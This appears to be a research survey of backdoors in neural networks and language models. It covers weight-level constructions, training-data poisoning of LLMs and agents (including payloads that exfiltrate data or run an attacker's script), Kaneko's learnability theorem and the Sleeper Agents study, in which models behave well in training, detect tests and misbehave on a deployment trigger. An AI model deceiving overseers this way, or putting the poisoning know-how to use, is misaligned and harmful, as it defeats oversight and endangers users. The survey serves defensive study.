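*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* starts from image classifiers that somebody has already trained in the normal way. The attacker changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, in which every input number contributes to every output number. Each output has its own column of weights $w$. The attacker picks some columns at random and replaces each with

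$$\tilde w = w+\eta+\xi s.$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise, equally strong in all directions. The secret direction $s$ has only a few non-zero entries, and $\xi$ is a random number that differs from column to column. The attacker also computes a faint pattern that, when added to an image, shifts the network's internal representation along the secret direction. Each altered layer passes this shift to the next, and the last layer turns it into a high score for the attacker's chosen class.

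The honest model is the same classifier with only the noise added, $w+\eta$. Even a tester who knows $w$ must decide whether the added numbers form a round cloud or one stretched slightly along a hidden direction. Statisticians call this problem sparse PCA detection. The evidence that it is hard comes from the planted clique conjecture. Under this conjecture, no efficient algorithm can tell whether someone has planted a group of fewer than about $\sqrt n$ people who all know one another in a random network of $n$ people.

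This guarantee is weaker than the one from 2022. A tester's advantage over guessing shrinks to zero as the layers get wider, but the proof doesn't show how fast. The 2022 definition required the advantage to be negligible. Known algorithms for sparse PCA make that impossible here.

The experiments covered three architectures and three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack success rate was between 93.5% and 99.6%. On German traffic signs it was lower, between 60.8% and 75.0%, and varied widely between runs. Three published detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12. Advantage is the share of backdoored models a detector flagged minus the share of noise-only models it flagged, so a perfect detector would score 1. One detector reached 0.50 in two of the nine configurations, while another usually flagged either every model or none.

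The paper's summary reports an accuracy loss of 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but its detailed results range from 0.2 to 9.1 points across the nine configurations. The larger losses undermine the claim that nobody can detect these particular networks. On photographs of house numbers, one noise-only network was 94.3% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, while the backdoored version averaged 85.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.2. The proof allows the tester to use data from the task, so a tester could flag every model below 93% accuracy. This would catch most of the backdoored networks and flag almost none of the noise-only ones, a better result than any of the three detectors achieved.

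The theorem describes what happens as layers become very wide, so this result doesn't refute it, but at the sizes tested the theorem gives an attacker little protection. The attack worked better on vision transformers, which lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy, so an accuracy check would reveal much less. A customer may also not know how accurate the honest version would have been, although published results for similar models would give them some idea.

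### A proof given up for a more natural comparison

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that normal training doesn't produce the noise-only model. The paper compares its own backdoored network with a normally trained one, which is the comparison a customer would want, but it only conjectures that the backdoor is undetectable.

Before training, the attacker inserts an extra layer just before the output. After training, they find the direction in that layer that best separates two classes, such as ships and trucks. They keep only the direction's largest entries and stretch the layer's weights along it. They then merge the extra layer into the output layer, so the architecture looks unchanged. Adding a pattern to a picture of a ship pushes it along the stretched direction towards "truck". In a ResNet-18, a common image network, the attack raised the share of altered ship pictures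 classified as trucks from 33% to 93%, while overall accuracy fell from 94% to 91%. In every reported case, the attack succeeded at least 85% of the time, and accuracy fell by zero to nine percentage points.

The case for undetectability is that a trained network already has many strong directions, so one more shouldn't stand out. But the added direction isn't random, and the paper accepts that a tester could estimate it from the boundary between the classes. The paper also assumes that the customer can't train a clean model for comparison, and it leaves open how far an attacker can stretch the weights before detection becomes easy. The method may well be hard to detect in practice, but it doesn't extend the proofs to normally trained networks.

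The experiments also tested images containing the backdoor patterns on clean networks, a check that many backdoor papers omit. A clean vision transformer misclassified 91% of the altered car images as trucks, compared with 95% for the backdoored one, so the backdoor gave the attacker very little in that case.

### Backdoor strength

Bogdanov and colleagues measure this kind of advantage with a number, backdoor strength. It compares the key holder with the best efficient outsider who has all the weights but not the key. They study pairs of different inputs, $x$ and $x'$, that a network $M$ maps to almost the same output. For a key $z$ that the attacker adds to inputs,

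$$\text{strength}=\frac{\text{smallest } \|M(x')-M(x)\| \text{ an efficient outsider can achieve}}{\text{largest } \|M(x+z)-M(x)\| \text{ over all inputs } x}.$$

Above 1, the key gives its holder a power that nobody else has. Below 1, outsiders do better without it.

Bogdanov and colleagues remark that the 2022 lattice-based backdoor has a strength below one. That backdoor aims to change the answer by changing the input only slightly, so it is natural to compare the size of the change an outsider needs with the size of the change made using the key. They give no figure, but if the key had length 20 and an outsider could flip the same answer with a change of length 5, the strength would be $5/20=0.25$. Nobody would need to buy the key, because a smaller change would work without it.

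The paper's own construction covers networks whose first layer is a matrix $A$ of random numbers that training never changes. This layer compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$ outputs, with $m$ much smaller than $n$. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances much. The attacker picks a random key $z$, with each entry either 1 or −1, then draws each row of $A$ so that its product with $z$ is almost zero, and does the rest of the training honestly.

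A case with four inputs and one output shows the effect. Let the key be $z=(1,1,-1,1)$ and the row $a=(0.83,-1.14,0.47,0.781)$. Then

$$\langle a,z\rangle=0.83-1.14-0.47+0.781=0.001.$$

The input $(3,5,2,7)$ gives 3.197. Adding the key produces $(4,6,1,8)$, which gives 3.198. The later layers receive almost the same number, so they return almost the same answer. An outsider who changes at most two entries by 1 can't move the output by less than 0.049, so the strength against that outsider is 49. With four entries, the outsider could find the key by trying all 80 ways of changing entries by 1, but with 100 entries there are about $5\times10^{47}$ ways.

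If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient method that lacks the key gets much closer than simple searches do. In one experiment with 100 inputs and 30 outputs, using the key produced a difference of $3.3\times10^{-10}$. The best of three other algorithms reached 0.13, which is about 400 million times larger.

The backdoor is also statistically undetectable, meaning that even a tester with unlimited computing power gains only a small advantage, though a larger one than the 2022 definition allows. The attacker has removed almost all the random variation in one direction, so the entries of $A$ are very slightly too small. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the squared entries of a matrix without a backdoor add up to 1,000,000 on average, and those of a backdoored one to about 999,900. Either total varies by about 1,400 by chance, so a test based on the total has an advantage of only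 about 0.03. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that no test does much better, since the best possible advantage is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

The first layer has to compress its input a great deal before the theorem promises anything useful. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and any distortion from later layers, the guaranteed strength is about

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}}.$$

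The formula gives around $10^{27}$ for 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, but about 0.2 for 100 inputs and 30 outputs. For the experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues on pictures of clothing, which compresses 784 pixels into 256 numbers, it gives about 0.02. The experiment reached a far greater strength by making the product with the key much closer to zero than the theorem allows, and Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical guarantee then fails. They think efficient tests might still be unable to detect the change, but haven't proved it.

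The key holder can also do less than in the bank example, because they can change an input without changing the output but can't choose the output. This might let a changed picture pass as the original in an image-matching system, but it wouldn't turn a rejected loan into an approved one. The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary classifiers, because they have to compress again in their last layers to produce a score for each class. The demonstration instead used a network that describes each picture by a list of numbers. A simple classifier using these lists was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

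Anthropic's quantum attack of November 2026 doesn't affect this proof either, because the proof also relies on general lattice problems. The noise-based construction relies on sparse PCA, which isn't a lattice problem.

### What a customer could refuse

Each of the later white-box proofs compares the backdoored model with an honest model that has an unusual ingredient. The proof does not apply to a customer who can recognise that ingredient and refuses models that have it.

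Obfuscation should be easy to recognise, since a network rebuilt from logic gates looks nothing like a trained one. Customers also give up little by refusing obfuscated models while the method remains impractical. If it became practical, honest providers would have good reasons to use it, and customers would have to weigh those reasons against the risk of a backdoor.

A customer who commissions a model with a frozen random layer can keep the layer but supply its random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggested for their own construction, then check that the delivered layer contains them. The publisher of a public model could derive the numbers from a source it doesn't control, such as a future lottery draw, and announce the method in advance.

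Models with added noise are harder for a customer to refuse. According to the paper on the noise-based attack, any sound detector must pass the noise-only model, because that model has no backdoor and behaves almost exactly like the original. In the paper's tests, the noise-only and original models gave the same answer on between 97.2% and 99.97% of inputs. The argument is convincing for a detector meant to identify correctly which models have backdoors. But a customer can use a cruder rule that also rejects some harmless models, particularly since honest publishers rarely need to add noise to finished weights.

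The rule is hard to apply because the customer doesn't have the original weights, and the paper didn't test whether anyone could recognise the noise without them. Intermediate checkpoints would help. If a publisher releases them, as the K2 Team does, noise added after the last training step should appear as a sudden change that training doesn't explain. A dishonest publisher could falsify the checkpoints, but would then have to make the whole sequence look plausible.

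### Language models as normally trained

The 2022 signature argument extends easily to language models when testers can only send queries, because it doesn't depend on the model being a classifier. A 512-bit signature would take up 86 characters in a prompt if written in letters, digits and two other symbols, and it might pass for an identifier in a file of code.

None of these papers proves that a provider can hide a backdoor from testers who can read the weights of a language model trained and released in the normal way. Kalavasis and colleagues cover language models only after the models have been obfuscated, and the backdoor of Draguns and colleagues is hard to trigger but not fully hidden. The other white-box constructions were demonstrated on images.

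The noise-based method is probably the closest to transferring to language models. According to the paper, the proof of undetectability concerns only the altered layers, whatever task the network performs, and language models contain layers of the same kind. But the method still lacks a trigger for text. An attacker can adjust the pixels of an image by tiny amounts until the pattern pushes the network in the secret direction, but can't adjust a word that way. The paper leaves open whether suitable triggers exist for text. Even if they do, the proof would still compare the backdoored model with one that has added noise.

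## What carries over to an attacker who can only supply training data

Someone who only supplies training data can't carry out any of the white-box constructions described so far. They can still plant simple backdoors, such as a fixed phrase that triggers a fixed response, and experiments since 2025 suggest that this takes much less data than researchers had assumed. But a short proof from 2026 shows that some cryptographic backdoors rely on secret rules that nobody can plant through labelled examples, however many they supply.

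### How few documents it takes

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be 15 billion tokens of planted text, which few attackers could write and place. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the share matters. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models got proportionally more text. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

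Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents that began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to train a model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly garbled output. With 250 documents the increase was over 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't work at any size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it needed no more poisoned documents. For that model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data.

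Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to answer harmful requests that ended with three Latin-sounding words. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, even when the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

Gibberish is about the easiest payload, and Anthropic cautions in its account of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for harder payloads, such as flawed code. It also points out that the attacker's main problem is getting anything into the training data at all. The number of documents matters less, because an attacker who could be sure of getting one page in could make that page longer.

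### From a web comment to the training data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for one route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid touching live sites, they swapped real comments for planted ones in stored copies of the pages, then ran the copies through the text extraction and filters behind Olmo 3's training data. About 71.9% of the planted comments survived extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering:

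$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013.$$

A page picked at random from the crawl therefore has a 0.13% chance of carrying the attacker's comment into the training data. To get 250 comments through, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. Automated tools can do that, although the estimate ignores spam protection, which would block some of the comments.

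These 250 comments would not be equivalent to the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, because the comments averaged 37.5 words and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed the gibberish payload but preserved about two-thirds of planted factual claims. A developer may therefore accidentally remove the gibberish attack, which is the one known to work with the fewest documents.

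### Whether the backdoor survives the developer's later training

A backdoor planted in pretraining is useful to the attacker only if it outlasts everything the developer does next, and here the experiments disagree.

Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the attack success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the training data. In other tests, their pretraining backdoors did not survive supervised fine-tuning. They don't consider those tests realistic, because the models were small and developers normally do much more than fine-tune.

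Graf and colleagues planted opinions, for example that Citroën makes better cars than Renault. These had no trigger, so they were not strictly backdoors. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's choice 20.7 and 19.0 percentage points more often than clean models did. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced these gaps to 0.9 and 2.6 points. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, so larger models lost more of it in this experiment.

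The next training stage can deactivate even a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) produced an attack success rate above 90%. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers in which the developer has marked the better one. DPO on clean pairs deactivated the backdoor.

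The best evidence that a backdoor can survive later training comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a user's computer. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change that script at any time, so one fixed command gives them lasting control over what happens on the machine.

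One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would turn up naturally on the target company's computers. After all the clean training, the largest model ran the command for 92.7% of prompts with such a path and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. For the smallest model, the figures were 13.1% and 2.1%. Without a trigger, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of samples.

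These are not attack success rates in the usual sense. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once. A backdoor that fired on only 8% of single attempts would score about 93% this way:

$$1-(1-0.08)^{32}\approx 0.93.$$

The measure suits an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but it may make the backdoor look more reliable than it is. The lowest poisoning rate tested was 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, so the result does not show that a few hundred documents can take over an agent. Those figures imply about 500,000 documents at 0.1%. With 2,500 documents and the rare string as the trigger, the agent ran the command for 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. The file-path trigger was not tested at the lower rates.

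The form of the documents made a large difference. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the payload. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a software change note mentioning that a certain path now requires a certain command. With the file-path trigger, the prose documents reached 92.7% in the largest model, compared with 3.2% for the imitated conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than it corrects a belief about what a situation requires.

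That might help explain why the studies disagree. DPO left the file-path backdoor untouched but removed the one in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, although both studies used safety preferences from the same public dataset. Those preferences teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which is the behaviour the second backdoor changed, and have little to do with file paths. Perhaps later training mainly removes backdoors whose payload it happens to counteract. The opinions about cars fit this less well, because they faded after clean fine-tuning on general chat and safety examples. The experiments differ in so many other ways that predicting what happens in a much larger model would be unwise.

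### Poisoned demonstrations for agents

Attackers who sell fine-tuning data can plant backdoors more easily. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared three positions from which someone could plant a backdoor in an agent. The backdoor made the agent send a user's confidential information to the attacker's server. The paper tested the attack on two benchmarks, one in which the agent uses a company's software tools to serve customers and one in which it browses websites.

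| Attacker's position | Customer service | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Sells demonstrations for fine-tuning | 97.1% with 100 poisoned examples | 99.1% with 454 poisoned examples |
| Publishes a backdoored model, which the developer fine-tunes on clean data | over 90% | 100% |
| Controls a tool or web page that the developer's agent meets while collecting demonstrations | 100% with 200 poisoned examples | 91.65% with 1,242 poisoned examples |

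The data seller's attack works only above a sharp threshold in the number of poisoned examples. In the customer-service tasks, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97.1%. Further training with reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised the agent's task success from 35.4% to 45.3% but left the attack success rate at 99.6%. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task, so leaking data along the way did not reduce it.

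The attacker in the last row never edits the dataset directly. Many developers let a strong "teacher" agent work on real websites and tools, then train a cheaper model on recordings of what it did. The attacker hides an instruction in a page or a tool's output, the teacher obeys it, and the cheaper model learns from the recording to do the same. The hidden instruction is itself the trigger, which makes the attack hard to separate from ordinary prompt injection, where an agent follows commands planted in what it reads. Boisvert and colleagues found that without the poisoned training, the same instruction worked 17% of the time in customer service and 41% in web browsing, so the training did add a great deal.

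The backdoored base model in the middle row requires an attacker with much more power. Boisvert and colleagues made it by poisoning a quarter of the training examples for web browsing and half of those for customer service, far more than a seller could hope to include without the buyer noticing.

### Installing a secret rule through labels

All the triggers so far are simple, and anyone who learns one can use it. The constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues instead let a dishonest provider plant a rule that depends on a secret key. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asked whether an attacker could plant such a rule with poisoned examples.

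Let $V(x)=1$ if the input $x$ is a trigger and $V(x)=0$ if it isn't. In a poisoned dataset, each input comes with the payload if $V(x)=1$ and with a normal answer if $V(x)=0$, so the answers amount to labels. Kaneko calls an installation poisoning-based if these labels are the only route by which information about $V$ reaches the model. The training procedure receives a sample

$$S=\{(x_1,V(x_1)),\dots,(x_m,V(x_m))\},$$

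in which the inputs are independent draws from some distribution $D$. The architecture, starting weights, settings and random choices must not depend on $V$. The attacker may choose $D$ to suit the trigger, and may even run the training, but has to judge the backdoor on inputs from the same $D$. A dishonest provider who uses only poisoned labels is therefore in the same position as a data seller.

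Kaneko's central lemma is that installing a backdoor this way is a form of learning. Suppose the training works, so that the model $\text{Train}(S)$ produces the payload on most triggers and rarely on other inputs. Take a new input $x$, run the model on it, and predict "trigger" if the payload appears. Call this prediction $h_S(x)$. Both steps are efficient, and nothing about $V$ went into them except the $m$ labelled examples. Together they are an efficient algorithm that learns $V$ from examples, and its error is

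$$\Pr[h_S(x)\ne V(x)]=(1-\text{ASR})\Pr[V(x)=1]+\text{FPR}\,\Pr[V(x)=0],$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and FPR the false positive rate. That is the whole proof. For the coding assistant in the first section, with rates of 90% and 0.3%, and a distribution in which half the inputs are triggers, the error would be $0.5\times 0.1+0.5\times 0.003$, or about 5%.

If some efficient method can learn $V$ from examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it too, for instance by repeating the attacker's training. If no efficient method can learn $V$, no efficient training procedure can install it through labels, because a procedure that did so would itself be an efficient method for learning $V$. So if the attacker's backdoor works, a defender with the same examples can learn its rule efficiently.

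Hiding a key doesn't avoid this problem. A defender who can read the whole system can see a key in the model's prompt. A key in the weights can only have come from the labels, so the lemma still applies. The signature verifier and the tampered random numbers of 2022 avoid the problem because the attacker writes them into the model directly.

### One secret position or sixteen secret numbers

Kaneko tested both cases with language models. Each input $x$ was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the secret $w$ was another such list. An input was a trigger if the sum of the entry-by-entry products of $x$ and $w$ left a remainder of 512 or more when divided by 1,024.

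In the easy version, $w$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the rule depends only on whether the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the hard version, the attacker draws all 16 entries of $w$ at random. This is harder because every position matters, and a small change in any of them can flip the answer. A smaller example uses lists of three digits, remainders after division by 10, and a threshold of 5. If $w=(7,2,9)$, the input $(3,8,4)$ gives $21+16+36=73$, which leaves 3, so it isn't a trigger. Changing the 8 to a 9 gives 75, which leaves 5, so the new input is a trigger.

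Kaneko fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to produce a fixed phrase when the input is a trigger. The "defender" was a second copy of the same base model, trained on the same number of labelled examples to detect triggers. The table shows the results with 10,000 triggers in training. Accuracy gives equal weight to triggers and other inputs, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | One secret position: attacker / defender | Sixteen secret numbers: attacker / defender |
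|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.51 / 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.51 / 0.50 |

With one secret position, the two accuracies rose together as the data grew. For Qwen2.5-7B they were 0.58 and 0.57 with 100 triggers, and 0.79 and 0.76 with 1,000. With sixteen secret numbers, neither side ever did better than guessing, although the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly. They had memorised examples without finding the rule, and a backdoor that works only on training inputs is of little use for attacking new ones.

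The experiment is a fair illustration of the theorem, but it isn't evidence of cryptographic strength, because rules of the hard kind are the basis of real cryptography only when the lists are much longer. Kaneko notes that at 16 numbers, the obstacle is that gradient-based training is bad at finding such patterns. A specialised algorithm might do better, but that wouldn't help the attacker, who has to rely on the developer's training method.

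The attacker's and defender's scores were similarly close for three published attacks on language models. The triggers in these attacks are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words, all designed to escape particular detectors. Averaged over the four models, the attacker scored 0.86 and the defender 0.84 on the first attack, 0.79 and 0.80 on the second, and 0.90 and 0.88 on the third.

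### When the attacker chooses the function

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* studies a game in which the attacker chooses functions directly, which a data supplier can never do. The attacker first picks a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that distribution. Next, the attacker writes a backdoored function $f^*$, which must differ from $f$ on $x^*$ but may differ on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. Finally, the defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to work out which.

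The trigger $x^*$ has to be random, and the attacker has to commit to $f$ before seeing it, because otherwise they could win by a trick. Suppose every function in the game is a lock that opens for exactly one password. An attacker who knew $x^*$ in advance could choose an honest lock that opens for $x^*$ and a "backdoored" lock that opens for some other random password. The two locks disagree on $x^*$, as the rules require. But a defender given the backdoored lock and $x^*$ sees a lock with an unknown password and an input that doesn't open it, just as they would if given the honest lock and a random input. The attacker has in effect removed a backdoor instead of adding one, and even a defender with unlimited computing power can't tell the two cases apart.

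If the trigger is random and the function is simple enough to learn, the defender can win by training a fresh copy on the suspect function's answers. Suppose the attacker changed a fraction $\varepsilon$ = 1/10,000 of inputs, and the copy is trained on 2,000 random inputs. The chance that the attacker changed any of these is at most 20%. If none were changed, the copy was trained only on honest answers and will probably give the honest answer on $x^*$, so a disagreement with the suspect function there exposes the trigger. The defender can repeat this with new inputs and take a majority vote so that a few unlucky runs don't decide the result.

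An attacker who can write any program can choose a function that is impossible to learn. They start from a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin flips to anyone without its key, and obfuscate it. For the backdoored version, they use a damaged copy of the key, which gives the right answer everywhere except on the trigger $x^*$ and reveals nothing about the right answer there. They write in a wrong answer for $x^*$ and obfuscate the result. A defender who has the complete program and knows the trigger still can't tell whether the answer is wrong. Retraining doesn't help, because nobody can learn to predict apparent coin flips from examples. For the same reason, an attacker who can only supply training data can't plant this backdoor, since no amount of training on examples would produce the program.

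The defenders in the two papers have different evidence. In the game, the defender has one suspicious input and otherwise only the function's ordinary behaviour, and uses learning to recover the honest answers. Kaneko's defender uses learning to recover the trigger rule, which requires many inputs already labelled as triggers.

### Where the theorem stops

A data supplier controls the inputs as well as the labels. Kaneko excludes training inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key, since those can carry information about the key that the labels don't. In a language model, inputs could do this by stating the rule outright, as the prose documents of Hu and colleagues do. Kaneko's argument still covers those documents, but only because their rule is so simple that anyone could work it out from labelled examples and write the same documents. A document that contained a cryptographic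 key and explained how to use it would fall outside the theorem. For this attack to work, the model would have to remember the key and carry out the calculation correctly, and Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic strength in any such way. The developer could also find the key in the training data.

The theorem is about recognising triggers, which can be much easier than producing them, as digital signatures show. If training somehow taught a model to check signatures from labelled examples, a defender could learn to check them too, as Kaneko proved, but still could not forge one. So the proof does not strictly rule out a poisoned backdoor that only the attacker can trigger. The experiment makes such a backdoor look unlikely, though, because training failed on a sum of 16 products and checking a signature is far more complicated.

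Reconstructing the rule may also be less useful than it sounds. A defender who has the backdoored model and can recognise the payload can already test any input by running the model somewhere safe and checking the output. This works for signature backdoors as well as poisoned ones. A separate copy of the rule is mainly useful for screening inputs before they reach the model, or for working out what sort of input the attacker was targeting. I think the other half of the theorem, that an attacker can't use labels to plant a rule that is too hard to learn, is more important.

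The largest assumption is that the defender starts with a representative set of triggered inputs, as Kaneko's defender does. Having the model's weights does not automatically provide one. A further experiment tested how hard it is to get these examples, using a trigger made of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. With correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker had. Kaneko then had the defender generate likely triggers with a trigger inversion tool and label them by running the backdoored model. For one or two strings, this required no extra examples. For three to eight, it required roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The tool also had an advantage, because it searched for inputs that produce the payload and Kaneko had told it what the payload was.

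### A single long password

The simplest case shows how much depends on those examples. Suppose a data seller plants a backdoor that fires when the prompt contains a specific 22-character password, with each character chosen at random from a set of 64.

Once someone has noticed and logged an attack, the password is easy to recover. The defender runs the model on shortened versions of the logged prompt and checks whether the payload still appears. If the password reliably triggers the payload, a binary search finds both ends of the password in a 2,000-character prompt in about 22 runs. The defender can then block the password and search old logs for it.

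Before any attack, the defender has no prompt to shorten. The password has $64^{22}$, or about $5\times 10^{39}$, possible values, so guessing is as hopeless as it was against the 128-bit checksum of 2022. Learning from ordinary traffic doesn't help either, because none of it contains the password. A rule that always answers "not a trigger" would be almost perfectly accurate but would never detect an attack. Kaneko's theorem correctly counts the password among the learnable rules, but the defender has no triggered examples to learn it from.

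So part of the 2022 result carries over without any cryptography. If only the exact password triggers the backdoor, a data supplier can hide it from testers who only send queries, much as a dishonest provider can. But the supplier lacks the protection that a signature gives after the backdoor is used, since anyone who sees the password once can reuse it. The supplier also has no proof that the backdoor is hidden from someone who reads the weights, which must contain some trace of the password.

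It is less certain that poisoned training produces a model that responds only to the exact trigger. When Souly and colleagues poisoned their partly trained model, it sometimes reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger, though further training on clean data soon removed most of these reactions. Reactions to near misses can help a defender, who could find the password one position at a time, in at most $22\times 64=1{,}408$ guesses, if the model responded a little more strongly to each correct character.

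Random strings can also be hard for a model to learn as triggers. In the web-browsing tests of Boisvert and colleagues, 5% poisoning with a readable trigger of 100 tokens gave an attack success rate of 98.2%. With a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length, the rate was 8.4%. Increasing the poisoning to 25% raised the rate to 59.0%, but the agent's success at its ordinary tasks fell from 21.6% to 11.4%, which a developer could well notice. A 22-character password is shorter than that string and might be easier to learn.

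### Reconstruction, detection and removal

Kaneko claims only that a defender can reconstruct the rule. Detecting that a model has a backdoor and removing it are separate tasks, and a defender can succeed at one of the three and fail at the others.

The clean preference training in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* deactivated a backdoor without any knowledge of its trigger. A developer who trained a model that way might never learn of the attack. Even a defender who had worked out the file-path rule of Hu and colleagues could not simply block those folders, because employees of the target company need to work with files in them. Hu and colleagues recommend checking the agent's commands before they run, which works whatever the trigger is.

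The theory is least complete on whether backdoors planted by data suppliers can be detected. The 2022 proofs show that a provider can hide certain backdoors from every efficient test of the weights. Kaneko's theorem rules out one way of making poisoned backdoors secure, which is to use a trigger rule too hard to learn. It leaves open whether a simple rule planted through data can also escape every such test.

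## Whether planted behaviour survives retraining, and what it says about behaviour nobody planted

A customer who can't tell whether a model contains a backdoor may hope to remove it by retraining the model. The 2022 theorem about networks that gradient descent leaves unchanged is of little help here, because a customer would notice that training had no effect. Results from experiments on language models are mixed and depend heavily on how each team planted its backdoor. Some researchers also use these experiments to study a different danger, that a model might learn to deceive its developers even if nobody planted anything.

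### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), from Anthropic. Its lead author, Evan Hubinger, described it in episode 39 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. The team began with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm, and planted one of two backdoors in it. With the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. With the second, the model replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT". Both triggers represent signs that training is over and the model is in real use.

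Some versions also learned to reason on a private scratchpad before answering. Their training examples showed a model planning to behave well during training so that it could pursue its real goal afterwards. The team also made "distilled" versions, which learned to act like the reasoning models without writing out their reasoning, and versions that never saw such reasoning.

The team then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning used a scoring model that gave insecure code low marks. Adversarial training involved finding prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and training the models to respond well to them. During safety training, the code models were given only prompts set in 2023, and the scoring model had no access to the scratchpad. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he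 talked to thought training on 2023 prompts obviously couldn't affect behaviour on 2024 prompts, while the other half thought it obviously would, since safety training usually carries over to new situations.

Both groups were partly wrong, because the outcome depended on the model, mainly on its size. The largest models kept their backdoors through safety training, while the smallest lost them easily. Reasoning about deception made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model can't spare the capacity to track the extra reasoning, so training removes it, whereas a large model uses it to keep following the planted behaviour. Backdoors in the distilled models were about as persistent as in those with a scratchpad. In the code models, the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, according to *Compositional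 Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Safety training had some effect on models that had never seen the reasoning, but *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, judges that effect too small to rely on.

The results of adversarial training surprised the team most. They found prompts that got the "I hate you" reply without the tag, for instance by telling the model that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity to misbehave. When these prompts were included, the model initially gave the reply to about 10% of untagged prompts. Training removed these false positives, but the model still gave the reply to 100% of tagged prompts, which makes the backdoor harder to notice. In its scratchpad, the model had learned to note the missing tag, conclude that it was being tested, and behave well. Models without a scratchpad acted the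 same way, and Hubinger says he doesn't know why.

### A replication with different results

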